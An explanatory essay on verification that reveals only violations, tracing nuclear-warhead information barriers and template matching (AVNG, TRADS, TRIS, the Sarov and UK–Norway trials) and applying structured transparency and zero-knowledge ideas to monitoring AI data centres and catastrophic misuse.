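# Monitoring that reveals only violations: warhead verification as a model for catching catastrophic misuse of AI

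## What would it mean for monitoring to reveal only violations?

Verification is the part of an agreement that lets each party check whether the others are keeping it. Arms control usually relies on satellites, inspectors, seals and cameras, most of which let one side look at what the other has. But there are some objects that no government will let a rival look at. A state that promises to dismantle a hundred nuclear warheads has to convince its rival that the containers going into the workshop hold real warheads, yet it cannot open one, or allow a sharp X-ray of one, without revealing how it builds them. Weapons laboratories have spent decades developing equipment for this case, above all the information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in a secret measurement and releases only the result both sides agreed to share, usually pass or fail.

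Warhead verification is one case of a wider problem, in which a host (the party under inspection) must prove something about an object or activity it cannot show, and an inspector must decide whether to believe the host. Computing papers usually call them the prover and the verifier. Companies that run AI data centres or AI chat services could now be hosts, as could biology laboratories and firms that make DNA to order. They have customers and trade secrets to protect, but a very small share of the possible uses of their equipment might kill a great many people. Could an inspector learn about that small share and nothing else?

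### Three demands

In a 2018 talk on surveillance, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel described a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without any tools, the officer can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a sniffer dog, the officer opens the bag if the dog barks and otherwise lets the owner walk on. An ideal dog reveals only whether the bag contains a bomb.

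Such a dog must catch violations, clear the innocent and leak nothing else. Meeting one or two of these demands is easy. An officer who opens every bag finds every bomb and accuses nobody wrongly, but sees everyone's belongings. A dog that never barks leaks nothing but misses every bomb. If the dog barks at every bag, it misses no bomb, but the officer then has to search them all, so failing to clear the innocent also exposes their belongings. Real detectors fall between these extremes. Making one more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, and the obvious way to reduce them is to measure in more detail, which captures more of what the host wants to protect.

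*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that the inspector can have secrets too. A test of whether an AI model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A host that sees the test in advance could also train its model to pass while defeating the test's purpose.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

Arms races are expensive, and a deal to stop one could leave both sides better off, yet such deals are rare. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. A state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because the inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy.

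In their model a host can secretly try to arm, at a cost *k*. In any one round the attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. If it does not succeed, monitoring catches it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the host admits inspectors. A deal can deter secret cheating when

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is the extra value the deal creates, which the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. *W* is the value of conflict to the host once it has armed, *V* is what the host gets if the deal collapses into punishment, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, since the host loses it if the new weapons appear or if monitoring catches the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. So *τ* has a minimum, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

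Openness also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Past some level of access, that state would do better to exploit what it has seen than to keep the bargain. This ceiling is the security requirement, and a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum access needed for monitoring lies below it. If inspections revealed no side information, the ceiling would disappear. Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, even if monitoring were imperfect. This is the best theoretical argument for an inspection that reveals only compliance, but it depends on a simplified model in which monitoring costs nothing and never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

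Their historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most of all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

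The most encouraging case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. It later proposed, among other things, a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without showing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also changed their view of inspections, concluding that their military was exaggerating the danger.

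Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures how much the settings matter, not how much arming the trade-off caused. Other things clearly affect whether rivals reach agreement. For example, Vaynman's later book finds that domestic political upheaval can open the way to arms control, according to a summary by the New Books Network.

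Coe and Vaynman consider, as one remedy, a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether the host is complying. This would remove the trade-off, but only if each side believed that the third party was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. Iraq had good reason to suspect infiltration. A pass-or-fail instrument is an attempt to build such a third party out of hardware, and it raises the same two doubts. Vaynman (2021) warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier, because states also weigh what else it exposes.

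### From rival states to catastrophic misuse

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the danger from individuals and small groups. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. None has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

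He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

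The case for surveillance then rests on ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea, control of materials fails if the materials are widely available, and deterrence fails against people who do not care whether they get caught. The remaining option is to catch them while they prepare. Bostrom's illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious footage goes to an officer. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

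Bostrom does not recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he leaves the overall balance undecided. He also concedes that even a system kept on standby would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true, but the argument does not require many. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be both willing and beyond deterrence, which in a world of eight billion comes to over 8,000 people. The number of them who could also acquire the skill matters more and is much harder to estimate.

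AI could change that number, since a capable model might supply some of the missing skill. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, Arms Control Today, 2026) argues that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom suggests a measure well short of the Panopticon, which is to watch a few places where black balls seem most likely to appear. For example, a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, and some laboratories could vet and monitor their staff.

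### Narrow monitoring

Garfinkel argues that we do not always have to choose between privacy and safety, because analysing data does not always require collecting it. Suppose the police know that one person robbed three banks. Traditionally, they would collect the records of every phone that used the masts nearby, which can cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a name that appears three times. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper on a cryptographic search that gives the police only the names on all three lists, perhaps one or two. The search is a form of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. A similar method compares companies' tax records and reveals only the discrepancies. Garfinkel believed, but was not certain, that Estonia had used it.

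These searches leak very little. They work because they apply a clear rule, that a name must be on all three lists, though an innocent courier's name might be on all three too. No comparably clear rule picks out a person who is preparing a biological weapon, which is much of the reason monitoring for misuse is difficult.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the general aim "structured transparency". A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a chosen flow of information, which specifies who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. The paper divides the task of enforcing such a flow into five components and uses a letter to illustrate them.

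| Component | What it guarantees | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to further facts about the input | The writer leaves sensitive details out |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the processing was honest | The unbroken wax seal |
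| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the intended use will hold | A safe with a combination that only the recipient knows |

Ordinary institutions struggle to provide all five at once. A person who hands over a copy of some data loses control of it. Facts are also hard to separate. A driving licence proves the holder's age to a doorman but also shows the address, and a birth date cut out of the card would convince nobody. Appointing a trusted overseer helps with both problems, but then somebody has to watch the overseer. Trask and colleagues think that cryptography can make facts easier to separate and let auditors test data that they never see. They acknowledge that it cannot make the purpose a good one. One must always ask "ideal for whom?", because a government could use the same tools to enforce a bad rule precisely.

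The idea has since become a working assumption in AI verification. Amodo's 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes structured transparency as the basis for every scheme. The parties would agree on a few claims to check, such as that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones, while the host keeps its models and its customers' data private. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the matter.

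### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two cryptographic tools recur in these proposals. The first, a commitment, fixes data in advance without revealing it. For example, a football fan might write down a prediction before the match, lock it in a box and give the box to a friend, but keep the key. The friend cannot read the prediction, and the fan can no longer change it. On a computer the box is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data, usually with random padding so that nobody can find the contents by testing likely guesses. If the host later produces the data, the inspector recalculates the fingerprint and checks whether it matches. A match shows that the data have not changed since the commitment, but not that they were true to begin with or that the host committed to everything relevant.

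A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green, and her colour-blind friend suspects that they are the same. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or leaves them, and brings them out again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can be right every time, but if she is bluffing, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty right answers should therefore convince him that the colours differ. He never finds out which ball is red, because he learns from each answer only whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew.

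Watchers could use the same tool to make themselves accountable. Garfinkel mentions work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency could prove to the public that it is applying an approved search rule without publishing the rule. But a proof about a file does not establish that the file describes the real data centre. Daley (2026) also observes in *Proving the Negative* that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own record reveals but cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

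### Four questions for any design

People can promise that almost any monitor reveals only violations. Judging that promise requires knowing what goes into the device, what comes out, who can check it, and what happens after an alarm.

The input matters because a device cannot leak information it never collected. The dog smells the air around the bag, but Bostrom's tag films everything, so the wearer has to trust whatever filters the footage afterwards. The output matters too, because even very short answers can reveal a lot if they come often enough. Daley warns that a series of summary reports on chip use might reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

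Both parties need some way to check the device, the inspector to be sure that its answers are true and the host to be sure that it reveals nothing more. Daley calls part of this "filterability", which includes the host's ability to verify what the inspector collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it conjecture whether monitoring of advanced AI computing can achieve this against a hostile state.

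Investigating an alarm can also reveal more than a violation. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so a suspicious signal would call for an on-site inspection, which was also a chance to spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not figures from technical experts. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

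## How does an information barrier turn a secret measurement into a yes or no?

### A warhead measured in the open

On 5 July 1989, five American scientists measured, without an information barrier, the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had organised the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to find out whether detectors could verify limits on nuclear weapons at sea. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011), Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered the warhead's release over the strenuous objections of the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory. A KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit. Counting some setup and calibration periods, the Americans collected about 24 minutes of data, roughly 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead.

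Their detector, a germanium crystal, sorted gamma rays by energy. Each radioactive isotope (a variant of an element with a particular atomic mass) emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a chart of the counts at each energy, called a gamma spectrum, has peaks that identify the material. The *Slava* spectrum contained the peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the two main materials of nuclear weapons. It also revealed details that nobody needed to confirm a warhead. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, explains that the weak signal from uranium-238 meant the uranium was highly enriched, and traces of uranium-232 meant it had been through a reactor.

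The rest of the spectrum can be sensitive too. Material between the source and the detector absorbs some gamma rays and scatters others to lower energies. The amount depends on the material and its thickness, so in principle the spectrum carries information about the layers inside the weapon. Cochran's team argued that a few measurements totalling less than an hour would not let anyone work out a design from scratch, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this.

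Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California started from a library of American warhead designs and looked for the design parameters that best fitted the Soviet data. Cochran heard that they had identified a two-stage "oralloy burner" (oralloy is highly enriched uranium), and did not think this would harm Soviet security. Even so, a state that has built warheads can clearly learn more from a spectrum than one that has not, and the host cannot take the spectrum back. Cliff and colleagues say that the measurement team took its readings at a single distance because readings at different distances might have revealed the weapon's separate stages and the gap between them.

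The experiment had no sequel. Later projects mostly assumed that the inspector must never see the spectrum.

### Inside the barrier

The attribute method is the usual way to give the inspector an answer without revealing the spectrum. MacArthur observes in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that any useful radiation measurement of a secret object is itself secret. But the equipment can compare the measurement with a threshold that both sides know, and they can then share whether the object passed.

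The most developed example was the Trilateral Initiative. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, looked for a way to put surplus weapons plutonium under permanent monitoring without revealing its shape or composition. The agency's normal instruments would have shown those secrets to its inspectors. This would have harmed both countries and might have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids them to help other states build nuclear weapons. Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* describes the three questions the parties settled on: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed mass.

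According to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), the second test is whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors usually contains much more plutonium-240. The parties had not yet fixed the mass threshold, which would probably depend on what each site stored.

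To use the AVNG, the instrument they specified, an operator puts the sealed container into a shielded chamber and closes the door. A germanium detector records the gamma spectrum, and a computer calculates the isotope ratio from it. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons in small bursts, so the rate of bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is there. Combining that amount with the isotope ratio gives the total mass of plutonium. Both detectors are meant to run at the same time, so that the computers need to hold secret data only briefly.

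The computers are deliberately primitive. They have no hard drives, and their programs sit on chips that nobody can rewrite. They store measurements in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The system compares the results with the thresholds and sends out only a yes or no for each question. These answers switch on green or red lights after passing through a data barrier, a connection that carries agreed signals in one direction only. The operator can select only a calibration, a background reading, a check of the neutron counter or a real measurement.

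Shielding keeps radio signals from carrying data out of the cabinets. A separate device, the "security watchdog", controls the power supply. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, it cuts the power to erase the data. The room also needs rules about what people can bring in. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information*, warn that even the best barrier imaginable would be useless if people could bring their own radiation detectors near the object, including the badges that record a worker's radiation dose.

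MacArthur advises designers to avoid acquiring secret data, but the AVNG collects a detailed spectrum and then discards nearly all of it, so it is more like Bostrom's camera tag than the sniffer dog. All the shielding, erasing and power-cutting is there because the machine holds the host's secrets for a while.

The inspector, by contrast, worries that a green light might mean nothing. Inspectors normally test an instrument on samples of the material they will check, but here those samples are secret. The AVNG therefore has an open mode, which measures unclassified samples and displays all the data, and a secure mode, in which only the lights work. Apart from the power supply, the watchdog has no direct connection to the measuring equipment. This gives the inspector some reason to expect the equipment to behave the same way in both modes, but it does not rule out tampering.

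American experts built two prototypes along these lines. The second measured six attributes, including the original three, and *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* records that a Russian delegation watched it measure a classified plutonium item. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the delegation also chose a sample for remeasurement and saw the system shut itself down when someone tried to breach the barrier. But both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, and Langner and colleagues report that the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. The barrier hid the data from the engineers as well as from inspectors. One proposed fix was a display of error codes that only the host could see.

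### The demonstration at Sarov

The Trilateral Initiative ended before anyone had used its methods on surplus plutonium, but the laboratories carried on. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built a complete AVNG under a contract with its American counterparts and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, give the mass threshold as 2 kilograms. The lights were right for every item. For the plutonium samples, that means the following pattern:

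| Plutonium sample | Plutonium present? | Isotope ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

The team also tested an "imitator", which contained no plutonium but gave off neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays. For the secure mode, the Russians filled in a groove that marked one container as unclassified, so the machine would treat it as secret.

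They then tested how the system responded to disruptions by opening the door of the electronics room during secure operation, opening the neutron counter in the middle of a run, pressing the emergency stop, and cutting the power at the circuit breaker. They also tried to calibrate the machine with an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should have. Kondratov and colleagues report that the system responded to all the tests as designed.

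The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed events by telephone, and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over unpredictable objects in the morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the footage. They also asked the people on camera by telephone to smile and wave.

This is good evidence that a complete attribute system can work. It is weaker evidence about the difficult cases, because none of the items was secret and the listed runs used only three of the four plutonium samples. The fourth, with a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, was on both thresholds, where small measurement errors matter most. The laboratories had tested the thresholds beforehand with samples made for the purpose, according to *Testing the AVNG* (2010).

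### Two smaller instruments

The AVNG fills a room, but a portable alternative already existed. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) in 1999 and tested it at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles American warheads. TRADS had to run on batteries and measure complete weapons. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes two processors in a sealed case. One analyses the secret spectrum, and the other runs the keypad and a display that can show only "yes", "no" or "failure".

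TRADS uses only one germanium detector, which limits it to calculating a minimum mass, because the outer layers of a piece of plutonium absorb many of the gamma rays from deeper inside. Seager notes that the threshold for passing may have to be considerably lower than the real mass. A lower threshold is easier for a genuine weapon to pass, but also for a smaller piece of plutonium.

The third instrument is an information barrier that Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing together in 2007. A state without nuclear weapons has a strong interest in checking that others are disarming, but it must not learn how to build a weapon by doing so. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a germanium detector connected to a small electronic unit made from ordinary commercial parts. A green light means that the declared radioactive material is present, and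 a red light means that there is too little of it or none. The unit then immediately deletes its data. Each country built a prototype, and they argue that joint design is essential when the only output is a coloured light.

Britain and Norway tried both prototypes in June 2009 in a mock dismantlement in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and British inspectors represented Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The "bomb" contained cobalt-60, a common industrial radiation source, instead of plutonium or weapons uranium. The prototypes worked, but cobalt-60 has two strong gamma peaks that are easy to identify, so the exercise was a better test of the procedure than of the measurement.

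| | AVNG | TRADS | UK–Norway barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Germanium detector and neutron counter | One germanium detector | One germanium detector |
| What it checks | Plutonium present, isotope ratio below 0.1, mass above 2 kg | Weapons-grade isotope ratio, mass above a declared threshold | Enough of the declared radioactive material |
| Output | Three green or red lights | Yes, no or failure | One green or red light |
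| Main trial | Plutonium samples at Sarov, 2009 | Pantex, 1999 | Cobalt-60 in a mock bomb, 2009 |

### No treaty has used them

None of these instruments has ever been used to confirm the dismantlement of a warhead under a treaty. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "somewhat mature" but finds that no treaty has used any of them so far. The big American-Russian treaties mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are much easier to see than warheads. Inspectors under START and its successor New START carried radiation detectors but used them to confirm that certain objects were *not* nuclear. New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

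The Trilateral Initiative probably came closest. In Mayhew's account, its biggest problem was that political support ran out before the technical and legal work was complete. The parties had also not agreed how the IAEA could be sure the equipment gave true results, who would pay (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year), or when plutonium would count as irreversibly removed from weapons use. Mayhew thinks they could have solved these problems with more time. That may be too optimistic about the equipment, since the two weapons states would have had to let a machine that a foreign inspector trusted come very close to their secrets. The next formal step, a modest one, is a United Nations group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification, which should start work in 2027.

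### What a yes or no gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. With three lights, the AVNG can reveal up to three bits about each item. The analyser used on the *Slava* sorted gamma rays into 4,096 energy channels. An information barrier therefore reveals far less than the full measurement would, but it still leaks some information.

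The threshold itself reveals information. A green mass light on the Sarov machine means the container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. If the parties set the threshold just below the true mass, a green light would nearly reveal the mass. A much lower threshold would reveal less to the inspector, but it would also let a cheat pass with less plutonium. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues describe the same trade-off for any attribute that must fall within a range.

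Measurement error complicates the choice further. MacArthur and colleagues note that the host mostly fears a genuine item failing by accident, while the inspector mostly fears a hoax passing. The host therefore prefers a lower threshold than the inspector does, and they must agree in advance on acceptable rates for both errors.

A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal more than a single answer. If an inspector could measure one warhead repeatedly and choose a new mass threshold each time, each answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The AVNG prevents this by not letting its operator change the thresholds. But even a fixed threshold, applied to several types of warhead, would show which types fall above it and which below.

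Could one put a number on the leak? Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, propose a way to do so. These Sandia researchers treat the barrier as a communication channel and ask how much the answer changes the inspector's beliefs about the secret. If *X* is the secret and *Y* is the answer, the average leak in bits is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*|*y*) log₂[*p*(*x*|*y*) / *p*(*x*)]

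Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the inspector gives to a possible secret *x* before the measurement, and *p*(*x*|*y*) is the probability after seeing the answer *y*. The formula averages over all possible answers. If no answer would change the inspector's beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal, so the logarithm and the leak are both zero. This happens only if the secret and the answer are statistically independent.

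In warhead verification, the yes or no usually reveals something about the secret measurement. An attribute system that tests for more than 2 kilograms of plutonium cannot keep the mass completely secret, however good its shielding, because the answer shows whether the mass is above that threshold. The realistic aim is to choose questions whose answers reveal very little about the design.

The leak also depends on what the inspector knew beforehand, which the host cannot find out. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore use the largest leak possible under any set of beliefs the inspector might hold. They tried this on a simulated object containing caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wants to prove that the object is legitimate without revealing which second isotope it contains, a secret of at most one bit. The container might hold either of the two legitimate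 objects, one of three fakes, or nothing.

The simulated barrier counts gamma rays in one band of energies and outputs "valid" if the count falls within an accepted range. For one width of that range, the worst-case leak was nearly 0.8 bits, most of the secret. An inspector can infer the isotope from the output if they have already narrowed the possibilities to a legitimate object with cobalt and a fake with yttrium, because "valid" then also means "cobalt".

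A narrower range leaked very little and still gave a reasonable amount of information about whether the object was legitimate. A second design, which accepted a separate range around each legitimate count, leaked a lot at every width. So two devices with the same two possible outputs can differ greatly in how much they leak. The particular numbers mean little outside this example, since they depend on the detector and the list of fakes, and the calculation covers only a single answer.

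There doesn't seem to be an agreed measure for real systems either. In the companion paper *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020) complain that the field has no equivalent of miles per gallon for comparing verification methods.

### Anything above the threshold passes

The 3.5-kilogram sample that got three green lights at Sarov was a laboratory reference sample with no warhead around it. The machine was working correctly, because attribute tests accept anything that meets the thresholds. This is their main weakness.

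How much it matters depends on the agreement. The Trilateral Initiative was meant to lock up surplus weapons plutonium, and putting 3.5 kilograms under permanent monitoring keeps that much out of bombs, whatever its shape. It matters more in a treaty on dismantling warheads, because a host could submit spare plutonium and keep the warhead. Spare plutonium is not scarce. In 2000, the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes, enough to fill 17,000 containers with 2 kilograms each.

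Checking more attributes would make a hoax harder. The second American prototype, for example, also estimated the age of the plutonium. But each extra yes-or-no result reveals more about the genuine item, and the parties would have to agree on each extra threshold. Uranium also remained a gap when the Trilateral Initiative ended, because its approach had been worked out only for plutonium.

Other evidence can partly make up for the limits of the attribute test. In the Norwegian exercise, inspectors combined the barrier with seals, cameras and room searches to follow the item through dismantlement. If inspectors have watched a warhead from its missile to the workshop, the host has much less opportunity to swap it for spare plutonium, so less depends on the attribute test. A stricter measurement would compare each item with a warhead the inspector already accepts as genuine, but the equipment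 would then need a detailed measurement of that warhead too.

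## How can an item be checked against a genuine one without showing either?

Template matching needs no thresholds. The parties first measure a reference item that both accept as genuine and store the result as a template that the inspector cannot read. They later measure each candidate in the same way. The equipment compares the two measurements behind an information barrier and shows only whether they match. The host never has to declare how much plutonium a warhead contains. A lump of spare plutonium should fail because it lacks the surrounding layers that shape a warhead's radiation.

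### Sixteen numbers

Pantex has used the method on its own stock since 1994. A portable gamma-ray system built by Sandia confirms which type of pit (the core of a warhead's first stage) is in a container. Sandia adapted the idea for an arms control demonstration in 1997, but a laptop did the analysis, and laptops are hard to inspect. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes the replacement, TRIS, which has a sealed two-processor case like that of TRADS. In the first version, the unit that digitises the detector's signal was outside the case. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) reports moving it inside.

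TRIS uses a sodium iodide detector, which blurs together gamma rays that a germanium detector would separate. The blurring does little harm, because TRIS only has to give similar readings for similar objects. It does not calculate an isotope ratio or a mass. TRIS adds up the counts in broad energy bands (16 in a table that Seager presented in 2007) and ignores two of them when it compares items. One of the ignored bands contains a peak from uranium-237, and the amount of uranium-237 varies from one batch of plutonium to another.

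TRIS allows an uncertainty of only 1% around the main uranium-235 peak but 20% in the band that contains americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. Without the wider tolerance, an old warhead might not match a newer one of the same type.

A template of 16 numbers contains far less information than a full spectrum, so there is less to steal. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest experiment, which records even less. It shines neutrons through an object and counts only those that arrive in two narrow windows of time. The two counts were enough to distinguish highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the genuine item, from depleted uranium, which stood in for the hoax. This hoax was fairly easy to catch because the two materials contain very different amounts of the isotope the instrument detects.

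### From counts to a pass or a fail

Radioactive decay is random, so even the same warhead never gives exactly the same counts twice. A band that averages 10,000 counts will typically be off by about 100, the square root of 10,000. The machine therefore has to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. A standard way to do this is the chi-square score:

*χ*² = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*N*<sub>*i*</sub> − *T*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / *T*<sub>*i*</sub>

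Here *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the template's count in band *i* and *N*<sub>*i*</sub> is the candidate's. The following invented example has four bands, and each measurement stops at 15,400 counts.

| Band | Template | Genuine item | Adds to score | Hoax | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 0.25 | 9,800 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,940 | 0.90 | 4,080 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 0.90 | 1,060 | 3.6 |
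| 4 | 400 | 380 | 1.00 | 460 | 9.0 |
| Total | 15,400 | 15,400 | **3.05** | 15,400 | **18.2** |

Suppose the parties reject any item that scores above 7.8. A genuine item will exceed that cut-off by chance about one time in twenty. If the hoax's counts in the table are averages over many measurements, the hoax will pass about as often. Raising the cut-off to 16.3 reduces false alarms to one in a thousand, but about a third of the hoaxes then pass.

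Counting for four times as long would expose this hoax almost every time, even with the higher cut-off. But no two warheads are quite identical, and a long enough measurement will also pick up differences between genuine ones, so TRIS needs tolerances. It divides the score by roughly the number of bands, so that random variation alone would give about 1, and accepts anything below 4. This margin helps genuine items pass despite their differences, but it also makes good imitations more likely to pass.

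The tolerance for a match has to be set by experiment. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, says that finding how tight it can be would take a large number of like and unlike items. Tewell reports that three template systems tried at Pantex clearly distinguished different types of weapon and component, but that identifying an individual item was very difficult. A match therefore does little to show that the same warhead has not been presented before, so tags and seals are needed for that. Tewell also leaves open whether the host should have to present something that ought to fail. Without such a test, the inspector cannot easily rule out a machine that passes everything.

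Uranium is harder to measure this way, because other parts of the weapon easily absorb the gamma rays from uranium-235. An Oak Ridge system avoids this problem by firing neutrons at the object. Yan and Glaser note in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that it correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component in a blind test, although apparently nobody had yet combined it with an information barrier.

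### Is the reference item real?

If the host supplied a hoax for the first measurement, every later hoax of the same kind would match and genuine warheads would fail, however precise the measurements were.

The usual solution is to take the reference item from a missile. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that a warhead taken at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit can be expected to be real, because a country's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. I see no serious gap in this argument for deployed weapons, because the host would have to put fakes on half its missiles to have an even chance of passing one off.

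The argument is weaker for weapons in storage, which include many of those awaiting dismantlement. For these, Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, suggest deriving the template statistically from many items that the host declares to be of one type. This would reveal a few fakes among many genuine warheads, but not a store full of identical fakes.

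Components pose another problem, because missiles carry complete warheads and a pit can be removed only by taking a warhead apart. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) proposes that inspectors closely monitor the dismantlement of one randomly chosen weapon of each type. The parties could then make templates from both the weapon and its parts.

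### Who keeps the template?

Dismantling an arsenal can take years, so the template has to be stored between inspections. The host will not let the inspector keep it, because it is a secret measurement of a warhead, but a host that kept it alone might replace it with one made from a fake warhead. Kane and colleagues mention "dual key" storage, which neither side can open without the other.

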